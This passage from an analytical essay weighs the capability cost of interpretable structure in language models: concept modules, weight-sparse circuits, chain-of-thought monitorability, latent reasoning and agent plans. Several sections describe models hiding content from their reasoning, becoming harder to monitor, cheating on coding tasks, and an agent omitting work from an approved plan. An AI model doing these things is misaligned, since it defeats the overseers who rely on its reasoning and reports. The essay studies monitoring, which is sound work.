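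This explanation is plausible, but it means that the study mostly measured how a problem in tiny networks fades. It doesn't show whether a small penalty remains afterwards, or whether that penalty grows. The loss floors don't show this either. They are about 0.7 lower with the module, but a list of concepts shouldn't make text more predictable than it is for an unconstrained model. The floors are probably lower because a fit to a few small runs can't distinguish a low floor from a steep slope.

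The budgets also span a factor of only about 50, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, rather than the "three orders of magnitude" that Madsen and colleagues claim. The plain models stop at $10^{20}$ and the concept models start at $10^{19}$, so their budgets overlap over only a tenfold range. For the diffusion models with the module, the report gives inconsistent exponents for how the best model size grows with compute, 0.686 in the text of an appendix and 0.503 in the table beside it.

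The study does show that the gap narrowed over the range tested, which is evidence against a penalty that grows rapidly from the start. But that narrowing could easily mask a difference in exponents as small as the 0.005 in the earlier examples.

### What Steerling-8B adds to the evidence

Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the study. Its loss was 2.72, compared with the 2.61 predicted by the fit with a floor. Under the power law alone, this 4.2% excess corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute with the exponent −0.072, or 2.2 with −0.053. These estimates are low because they ignore the floor.

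The shortfall isn't the tax, because both numbers describe models with the module. But a forecast that can miss by a factor of about two in compute isn't accurate enough to show that an offset is small and fixed. The miss may also have other causes. Late in pretraining, the schedule hid so many tokens that the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, and the training text contained too little mathematics and code. Mid-training on another 150 billion tokens raised MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4% and the GSM8K mathematics score from 14.0% to 44.4%.

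Measuring the tax at this size would require training a second eight-billion-parameter network on the same text with the same recipe but no concept module. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores in percent across seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

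| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | n/a |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

They write that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of the others on average, and it is indeed about 11% below the mean of the six base models. The instruction-trained version is 26% below the mean of its five rivals. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the list, is far ahead in both columns. The rivals had more compute and different training text, so the comparison can't show whether the concept module lowered Steerling-8B's scores.

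### The price of closing the residual channel

When the residual channel is open, the named and unnamed concepts don't constrain the model, because anything they miss still reaches the output. Madsen and colleagues trained a network of about 1.5 billion parameters without the channel, and its loss was higher throughout training than with it. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the channel. They kept the channel because they couldn't tell how the performance gap would grow in a larger model.

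This is the most direct measurement of how much a binding version hurts performance, and the drop was substantial even though the network could still use over 100,000 unnamed concepts. But readability may not account for the whole drop. To save parameters, the module builds every unnamed vector from the same 256 basic vectors, so without the residual channel the output layer can receive only a mixture of those 256 vectors and 16 named concepts at each position. The network's hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, and any layer this much narrower would discard information, whether or not people could read it.

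A full-size unnamed part would widen the path. Madsen and colleagues tried one only with the residual channel still open, and it left capability unchanged. The missing experiment is the full-size version with the channel closed. If it removed most of the penalty, that would point to compression as the cause. This would be good news for the design in general, but more of the computation would go through unnamed concepts.

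Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement from February, reports the more encouraging result that removing the residual channel from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results can both be right. A network that trains with a channel that is sometimes partly blank can learn to manage without it, while one that never had the channel may learn less well throughout training. Training with the channel open and closing it afterwards could therefore create a bottleneck the model can't bypass, with little loss in performance. The benchmark scores in the announcement don't settle this, because a model can often still pick the right answer from a short list after its predictions have become less precise.

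### How much of a prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 0.876 of Steerling-8B's predictions after mid-training. They calculate this *concept contribution* from the three parts of each token's score and average it over many predictions:

$$\frac{|a_y| + |b_y|}{|a_y| + |b_y| + |r_y|}$$

The numerator includes the unnamed concepts, which are no easier to read than the codebook entries in a next-concept model, so a model that ignored its named concepts could still score close to 1. They report no separate figure for the named concepts. When they used a full-size unnamed part in the smaller network, the score rose from about 0.80 to 0.90 with no change to the names.

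The absolute values also hide cancellation. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual channel adds 1. The concept contribution is 0.9, even though the residual channel supplied half of the final score of 2. So 0.876 doesn't mean that a person can explain seven eighths of what the model predicts.

Three other measures improved with compute in both concept families. The first is the concept loss, which tests whether the model activates the right names. The second is the overlap between named and unnamed concepts. The third is *alignment*, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well a concept's name matches the words that the concept makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger networks mostly improved the recognition of concepts and the separation between named and unnamed ones, while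 more text improved alignment. These results go against the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret, at least for the part of the network that the training shapes.

Steerling-8B's concept loss is weak evidence that the model detects concepts. The loss is 0.002 averaged over all 33,732 labels, but in tests on new text a chunk had only about eight of them. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would therefore score about 0.0023. Guide Labs also reports a score of 96.2% for telling texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, which is better evidence because guessing would give 50%.

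The overlap results are less reassuring. Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B's overlap of 1.55 as better than predicted, because lower is better and the fit to total compute predicted 2.16. But the same post recommends a more detailed fit that treats model size and training text separately. That fit predicted 0.62, and the actual overlap was about two and a half times as high. Overlap then rose to 2.86 when the model was trained to follow instructions. When unnamed concepts carry the same information as named ones, a topic may play a large part even if its named concept contributes little.

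### Whether the names stay true

A network trained on labels will learn to produce them, but it might not use them for what their names describe. In that case, the network would only appear interpretable. Madsen and colleagues discuss one form of this problem, concept leakage, in which a concept's activation also carries unrelated information. In their example, a concept named "sports" also encodes gender. The concept's contribution can still be calculated exactly, but its name no longer fully describes that contribution.

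One of their smaller experiments suggests that this pressure is real. During pretraining, the correct labels normally replace the model's own named activations about half the time. Without these replacements, the model's capability didn't change, but its alignment score stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 for the normal schedule. Capability didn't depend on the concepts matching their names, and without regular correction they matched less well.

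The names still fit their concepts after Madsen and colleagues phased out the correct labels entirely during mid-training. Alignment was 3.77 at the end, compared with 3.73 before. But they also added a training objective that pushes each concept towards the words typical of it, which is close to what the alignment score measures. They used it for only about 1% of the tokens, so it may have had little influence, but it still makes the score weaker as independent evidence.

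*Steering* is a more demanding test because it checks whether changing a concept changes the text. They add a concept's vector to the hidden states as the model generates text. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, Mistral-Small gave the results two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for the quality of the text. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

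| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The concept vectors clearly affect what the model writes. But after pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly Madsen and colleagues injected them, so the module's readout missed them. They fixed this by training the module to report any concept they inject. This makes steering more reliable, but a correct reading after an injection no longer shows that the module would notice the same concept when it arises by itself. The judge, Mistral-Small, wasn't fully independent because it had also named the concepts.

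Methods that interpret a network after training have similar and perhaps worse problems. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, which split a finished model's hidden states into features that people then try to name. Autoencoders with different random starting points found different features, and random baselines did as well as trained autoencoders on some tests. A list fixed before training at least gives every model the same vocabulary, and its contributions to the output are exact. Madsen and colleagues also describe PRISM, another 2026 design, which builds each prediction from learned prototypes. Each prototype is tied to a group of similar training texts, so a reader would see examples instead of names and could judge what they have in common. So far PRISM exists only at a much smaller scale.

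### A topic label is not a plan

Steerling-8B's labels describe the text that the model is writing at the moment. Chunks of web text, which makes up most of the corpus, average a little over 100 tokens, and the labels of each chunk apply to the whole of it. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$, training uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

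$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}\left(1 - k_{c,t}\right)$$

The Brandt passage has 28 tokens, so it would fit in a single chunk. Its labels might include biography and chemistry education, but they wouldn't show that her birthplace comes first or her job last. The concept loss requires only that the right name be active at any one masked position. It doesn't require the model to predict what the next chunk will be about.

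The design still allows a little lookahead. When Steerling-8B starts a block, all 64 positions are masks, but the module can already show which concepts are active at each one. This gives a readable forecast of up to 64 tokens, much longer than the four-token groups of NCP-ArchPreview. None of the four measures tests how well these early readings predict the finished block.

Atlas could support a proper plan with little further work, since it has already labelled every chunk of the training text in order. A developer could train the module to predict the next chunk's labels, then compare the result with a plain network at matched compute. That would combine the readable names of Steerling-8B with the lookahead of next-concept prediction. The list of labels would need to change for oversight, though. About 33,600 entries describe subject matter, about 80 describe tone, and only eight are relevant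 to alignment. A monitor could learn from these plans that a paragraph will be about accounting, but could seldom use them to predict whether it will be honest.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The concept module leaves everything before the last hidden state as hard to read as in any other network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself readable. They trained small Transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had only a few connections and a person could follow them.

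They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target, and the part that remained was the *circuit* for that task. At the same pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models.

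The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron near the start detects a quotation mark, and another detects which kind it is. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions, uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and the second's to reproduce it. When Gao and colleagues removed only the nodes in a circuit, performance on its task collapsed.

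In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Longer lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. Knowing only which topics were active wouldn't have revealed this weakness. However, each circuit took about a researcher-day to understand, and they picked three that looked simple.

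The comparison of circuit sizes matches the sparse and dense models on loss, but the sparse model needs more compute to reach that loss. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total. Gao and colleagues also keep dense gradients, so training calculates an update for every weight, including those that stay at zero. If the hardware has to process the zeros too, a training step takes as much compute as it would for a dense model with 10 billion weights. Gao and colleagues call their sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and consider them unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

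Gao and colleagues' scaling results resemble those of the concept module in one respect. If the total number of weights stays the same, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of working weights the same lowers the loss and shrinks the circuits. Scale eases the trade-off between capability and readability, but so far only in models with up to tens of millions of working weights. They describe scaling further while keeping the circuits readable as an open challenge.

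For this reason they also tried leaving the capable dense model unchanged and training a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' hidden states at each layer. The bridges let them replace part of the dense model's computation with the sparse version and check whether the output stays close. The results are preliminary. To gain readability this way, a developer would have to train and run a second model, but the first would lose no capability.

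## The price of keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

Researchers built Steerling-8B and the weight-sparse models to find out whether readability is practical, whereas leading commercial models write readable intermediate text because it helps them solve hard problems. These commercial models' chains of thought are by far the largest case of readable intermediate structure in use, although they mix plan units with calculations, guesses and checks. Developers have scaled these models up while competing with one another, so the models come close to a field test of whether readable structure lasts.

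### Why written reasoning spread

People first obtained chains of thought by asking ordinary chat models to think step by step. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, this made the models more capable and moved more of the relevant computation into natural language, so there was no tradeoff between the two.

Writing out intermediate results helps because a network can apply only a limited number of steps in sequence before each token, at most 40 if it has 40 layers. It can look back at earlier positions, but each layer sees only what the layer below produced there, so looking back doesn't add steps to the sequence. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. A calculation that needs 400 layers' worth of dependent steps therefore takes about ten passes through the network, with a token written after each one.

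OpenAI explains that developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before answering, and reinforcement learning then favours whatever text helps the model reach a correct answer. Developers also avoid penalising what the text says. By contrast, a chat model that thinks aloud on request has to look helpful and harmless, which makes its reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

How much written reasoning improves a model's performance depends on the task. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, turning thinking on added almost ten points in mathematics and less than one in writing. Where written reasoning helps, the gain is large enough to justify using it, as also seems true of the unlabelled codes in NCP-ArchPreview. But the reward in reinforcement learning depends on the answer, not on whether a person can follow the text. The text is readable mostly because the model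 learned to write from human text before reinforcement learning began.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI released a set of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, and the study appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Monitoring Monitorability*. The evaluations are of three types:

- *Intervention* evaluations change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
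- *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- *Outcome-property* evaluations test whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of the true cases and flags 10% of the rest scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

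In intervention evaluations, a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint, so OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer 20 times with the hint and 5 times without it, the hint accounts for about 15 of the 20 answers, and the score adjusts for the other five.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Most of the frontier reasoning models that OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable, and longer reasoning usually made them more so. Monitorability was very low on one set of tasks, which tests whether a monitor can tell when a model is trying to please the user.

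The evaluations allow the text to leave out steps. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows the times tables can still follow the text. This standard is lower than the coverage measured by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, but it is more practical because nobody can check a text against everything a network computed.

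### The size of the monitorability tax

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared their monitorability at equal capability. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its hidden states. Replacing a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned at length made monitoring easier but used more compute, and capability was slightly lower than if the large model had used that extra compute. This trade-off is called the monitorability tax.

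These were experimental models, so the results don't give a price for choosing one commercial product over another. But simple arithmetic shows how the cost behaves. At two operations per parameter per token, the compute for one answer is roughly

$$C_{\text{answer}} \approx 2NT$$

for $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens. If the family followed the Chinchilla ratio, training compute would grow with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model would have about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The smallest could then write ten times as many tokens for the same compute. If the large model needs 1,000 tokens for a problem and the small one needs 20,000, the readable option takes twice as much compute. At 50,000 tokens it takes five times as much.

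A user may also have to wait longer. A small model produces each token faster, but it has to write them one after another, and OpenAI's comparison didn't include waiting time. Инк, a Russian business magazine, points out that longer reasoning can noticeably increase spending and delays for companies that handle millions of requests.

The evidence for this trade has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability was clearly off the trend. OpenAI also measured capability on the same kinds of task it used for reinforcement learning, so a small model might compare less well with a larger one on unfamiliar work.

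Developers can choose when to accept this tax, using the small model at high effort for risky tasks and a configuration that uses less compute for everything else. OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and takes extra compute only when someone asks the questions. The useful information was mostly in the new chain of thought, and giving the monitor only the model's reply helped less.

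### The case for reasoning without words

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computation in hidden states, lists several inefficiencies of chains of thought. Most tokens keep the language grammatical and coherent and add little to the argument. The model also has to convert its internal state into a word at every step and then work from that word. Each token takes a full pass through the network.

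Converting a hidden state into a token can lose a lot of information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it in OLMo-3-7B has 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits if each number takes 16 bits. Most of those bits are probably not useful to the next step, and the model can still access its earlier hidden states. Even so, a calculation that has to continue from the top layer back to the bottom can pass its result down only through the token. This limit makes it easy to understand why Silver and Sutton predict that self-learning agents will find a better medium for thought than human language.

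In *latent reasoning*, the network carries intermediate results from step to step as vectors. One way to do this is to run a block of layers several times before choosing a token, as a *looped Transformer* does. If the 40-layer network runs 20 of its layers four times, each token gets 100 layers of sequential computation, and the 400-step calculation needs about four passes through the network instead of ten.

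Each token also takes 2.5 times as much compute, so the looped network saves compute only if it writes less than 40% as much text as before, or if the loops let it replace a larger network. In the first case, it saves compute by writing less for people to read.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, writes that studies have found looped Transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which means the standard network would need two to ten times as much compute. That would be a stronger incentive to adopt the design than next-concept prediction offers, where the ordinary network needs about 1.74 times the compute.

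But Kahn doesn't name the studies or say how large their models were. Small networks may gain more from repeated layers than large ones, as small GPT-2 models did from extra layers in the ConceptLM experiments. The figures also compare different architectures, and a standard Transformer can write a long chain of thought, a short one or none. To measure how much compute it takes to keep reasoning in readable text, researchers would have to compare a looped model with an equally capable standard model that reasons in text, and count all the compute each uses per answer.

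The largest known test is in a commercial product, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The Information first reported that OpenAI used looping in part of the model, and Kahn reports the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes looping as a way to let a model think for longer before each token of its chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave a sparser text that is harder for people to understand.

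The evidence therefore shows that latent reasoning can work at the frontier as part of a system that still writes text. It doesn't show whether a model could give up written reasoning altogether without losing capability, or how much the loops contributed to Astra's results. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that latent reasoning is harder to check, because people can read and verify a step written in words but can't directly interpret one in a vector of real numbers.

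### Reported trends to December 2026

In OpenAI's 2025 study, monitorability rose during the early steps of two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs were a small sample and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

Scores on one test in that study did seem to fall late in a run, but Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. When a change to the task has no real effect, chance alone makes the measured effect positive about half the time, and the old method kept all those cases. Their correction splits the 30 samples for each condition into two groups, using 18 to decide whether an effect is large enough to count and the other 12 to measure it. From about step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of the problems passed this filter, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps.

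That correction, published in April 2026, makes it harder to dismiss a decrease in monitorability that OpenAI reported in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card called the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and reported lower monitorability than Sol at most output lengths. The gap therefore isn't only a difference in how much the two models write. This matters for the tax because a developer would have to generate more reasoning than before to get the same view of the model, or use an older model.

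OpenAI also measures how well models can follow instructions to change their own reasoning text. It prefers low scores, because a monitor can rely less on text that the model can control. For chains of thought of about 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports scores of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence about Astra is favourable. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But if the flags came from a monitor that reads the reasoning, a model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer of them. OpenAI thinks the risk is probably limited mainly to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the arithmetic about layers, because a long calculation still has to pass through text.

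OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it can control what it writes. Models reason better without writing when the pretrained model has lower perplexity, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.

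OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales to more intelligent systems. The two measures can also fail to track what they stand in for. Инк reports that in some tests, models with more control over their text were no better at avoiding detection than those with less.

The finding about perplexity is the most troubling one for readable text, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Every improvement in the base model lets it do more reasoning before it needs to write, so latent reasoning can grow without anyone choosing it. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar on a much smaller scale, when larger Qwen-3 models planned for a coming word and smaller ones didn't.

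The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion from its own measurements. In December 2026, its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected when AISI published its concerns in May. The researchers rated mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would take to solve them. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best result for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

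These times are estimates of difficulty, and competition mathematics is a narrow test, but they show how quickly the set of tasks that require written reasoning can shrink. Without written reasoning, no earlier model in the test would have been able to solve a problem rated at 20 minutes, and Astra can now solve problems rated at twice that time. According to the same report, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

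Newer releases haven't reversed the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's newsletter review of OpenAI's system card for its next models, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers commonly use one model to review another's actions and reasoning, and that the reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence.

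Opinions differ on how quickly chain-of-thought monitoring will become less useful. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now ask of it. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder, for reasons that don't depend on looping, but Kahn quotes him as saying that "there are things we can do to strengthen it". The one-year estimate is based on a few generations of models from one developer, and the change from Sol to Astra was unusually large, so a simple extrapolation could easily be wrong.

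### What carries over to architectural plans

The history of chain of thought is evidence that developers will adopt readable intermediate structure when it makes models more capable. It is weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices for readability itself, since for years they didn't have to. Astra may be an early case where a developer did. If Pachocki's account is right, OpenAI limited Astra's looping to keep the text legible, giving up an unknown amount of efficiency.

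The case is a poor guide in one respect, because the architecture of a reasoning model doesn't require readable text. The model's limited depth forces it to write tokens to do long calculations, but people don't have to be able to read them. Even if the design stays the same, the model may need fewer tokens because it does more of the computation in its hidden states, it may leave out steps that a monitor would need, and its text may become harder for people to follow. A company could lose most of its ability to monitor the reasoning over several model generations without anyone deciding to give it up.

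An explicit plan unit is harder to lose. Steerling-8B has a concept module between its last hidden state and its output, and a developer who wants to remove it must train a different model. Removing it would therefore be a visible decision that colleagues or regulators could question.

But a plan unit can stay in place while its content becomes less useful, as happened to the concept names when Madsen and colleagues left out regular correction. Training shapes both written reasoning and named concepts by how much they help with the task, which doesn't ensure that they keep their meaning.

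Developers can adjust the overhead of a chain of thought by lengthening it for one risky task and shortening it for the next, whereas a concept module or planning layer affects every answer once training is over. Adjustable overhead is more attractive for a model that answers mostly harmless questions, but a fixed structure has the advantage of always being on, which helps when a model's dangerous moments are hard to predict.

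A reasoning model's hidden states serve as a residual channel, carrying computation that doesn't appear in the text. Results from OpenAI and AISI indicate that this channel's capacity grows as models improve. Steerling-8B has a similar channel, but its developers can calculate how much of each output score came through it. No one can do this calculation for a chain of thought, so researchers have to estimate the channel's size indirectly, by removing the text and testing what the model can still do.

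## Planning structure in deployed systems

A concept module may be harder to remove than a chain of thought, but a developer must first deploy one. Many language model developers have adopted a form of look-ahead that people cannot usefully read. Readable plans have reached users in a simpler form, as a list of steps that a coding or research assistant shows before it starts work. Self-driving cars are the closest commercial comparison, because one leading company kept readable intermediate outputs in its driving system while two rivals chose a single network.

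### Multi-token prediction as a training signal

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which brought multi-token prediction to a frontier-scale model. It learns to predict the token after next as well as the next one. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains the mechanism. In the Ada Brandt passage, once the model has read "She studied", it works like this:

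1. The main network produces a hidden state and uses it to predict the next token, "chemistry".
2. An extra module combines that hidden state with the vector for "chemistry". During training this is always the token from the real text, whatever the main network predicted.
3. The module passes the result through one Transformer block and predicts the following token, "in".

Training minimises the ordinary next-token loss plus a weighted average of the extra losses:

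$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\mathcal{L}^{(k)}_{\text{MTP}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of extra tokens, which is one for DeepSeek-V3, and $\lambda$ is their weight in the loss. Training on the module's errors also updates the main network, which therefore learns to keep information in its hidden states that helps predict the token two positions ahead.

Two model developers have published tests of the benefit. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that multi-token prediction improved results across its benchmarks, especially on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. It gave the extra loss a weight of 0.3 and later reduced this to 0.1. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 105 billion tokens. Adding the extra module raised benchmark scores significantly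 and increased training time by 7%, but barely changed the loss on held-out text.

Whether multi-token prediction makes a model less capable for the same training resources depends on the measure. Mellum used 7% more resources with no improvement in loss, but its benchmark scores improved. ConceptLM showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek's own comparison can't settle whether the gain justified the compute because, as the review of its techniques points out, it leaves out the extra training time.

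### Multi-token prediction for speed

The same module can also serve as the drafter in speculative decoding, because the main network can check the drafted token in the same pass that computes the next one. If the main network accepts a share $a$ of the drafts, each pass produces $1 + a$ tokens on average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an acceptance rate of 85–90%, which works out to 1.85–1.90 tokens per pass, and a measured speed 1.8 times that of ordinary decoding.

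The main benefit is a shorter wait for each user. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek reports that the method slightly reduces throughput, the total amount of text its hardware can produce in a given time. It considers the trade worthwhile because reasoning models write so much text that speed matters a great deal.

Later developers have worked on longer drafts. DeepSeek-V3 has one module that was trained to predict one extra token but used to draft two. The second token was less reliable because the module had not been trained to predict it. GLM-5 was instead trained with three modules that share parameters, so they take no more memory than one. *GLM-5* (2026) reports an average accepted length of 2.76 tokens, against 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2, on the developers' own private set of prompts.

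*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen, LongCat, GLM, Ling, NVIDIA, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Kimi as developers whose models use DeepSeek-style modules. Google's open Gemma 4 models also have a small drafter, which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents as a tool for speculative decoding. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained the drafting module of its latest open models for 100 billion tokens while keeping the rest of the network frozen. That phase could not have made the main network better at looking ahead, so NVIDIA must have considered the faster decoding worth the compute.

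These modules are not explicit plan units. Each prediction covers a single token, and the main network discards drafts that don't match its own predictions. MiniMax notes that output quality is identical to that of ordinary decoding, and the Mellum developers remove their module when they evaluate the model. The drafts are readable because they are ordinary words, but a monitor would see only the next two or three tokens a moment early.

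### Sentence-level and concept-level prediction

No widely used language model is known to predict sentences or concepts before it writes them. If NCP-ArchPreview is the largest model of its kind, as its team believes, then much larger models such as DeepSeek and GLM have no comparable planning layer. Guide Labs offers Steerling-8B as a product, but the model's concepts describe the current text rather than what it will write next, and it is far less capable than the leading models.

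OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark results and safety evaluations for their flagship models but seldom describe their architectures. The public learned about the loops in GPT-6 Astra from a news report. A closed model could contain a concept-level planner without outsiders knowing, but a hidden planner would do little for public oversight.

### Plans that users approve

Coding agents and research assistants show plans in ordinary language. They need no special architecture to do this, because any capable chat model can write a list of steps on request.

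Google added Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report on a question, to its Gemini assistant in December 2024. It first shows the user a multi-step research plan to revise or approve. In its announcement, Google presented this as a way to keep the work under the user's supervision. For a question about the Swiss dye industry, the plan might list the main companies, their export markets and their wartime production. A user who cares only about working conditions can change the plan before the assistant spends several minutes reading irrelevant pages.

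Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it can read a project's files but can't change them. It studies the code, proposes a plan, and starts editing only after the user approves. Anthropic explains in its documentation that an agent that begins coding immediately may solve the wrong problem. It also advises users to skip planning for small, obvious changes because of the overhead.

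The economics of this step are simple. Suppose it takes $c$ minutes to produce and read a plan, a failed run wastes $R$ minutes, and the plan exposes a misunderstanding in a share $p$ of runs. Asking for a plan saves time when

$$pR > c$$

If reading a plan takes one minute and a failed run wastes 20, reading plans saves time overall when it catches a misunderstanding more than once in 20 runs. It almost never saves time for a change that the agent could finish in a minute, which matches Anthropic's advice.

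This benefit differs from the one Song looked for in outlines, because a user who approves a plan gives the model information it lacked about what the user wants. The plan could therefore improve the result even if it did nothing for a model working alone.

These plans only loosely constrain the agent. Claude Code enforces the pause before editing, but once the user approves, the plan is just more text in the model's context. In the terms used for other designs, the agent has a wide residual channel, so it can do something else if it finds that a step doesn't work. A careful user therefore still has to compare the final changes with the plan.

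The plans are also a poor tool for detecting bad intentions. The model writes them to get approval, so they have the same weakness as the reasoning of ordinary chat models that think aloud. A user can easily spot a misunderstanding in a plan, but an agent hiding part of its work could leave that part out.

### Driving systems with readable parts

Self-driving systems have to plan, because a car can't change speed or direction instantly. The main plan is a *trajectory*, the path and speed planned for the car over the next few seconds. In older systems, separate modules found the objects around the car, predicted their movements and chose a trajectory. Engineers decided what each module passed to the next, much as they did in data-to-text pipelines. An end-to-end system replaces the modules with one network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

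Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has moved towards fewer and larger networks but kept some of the structure. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes three connected parts:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar, and reacts quickly.
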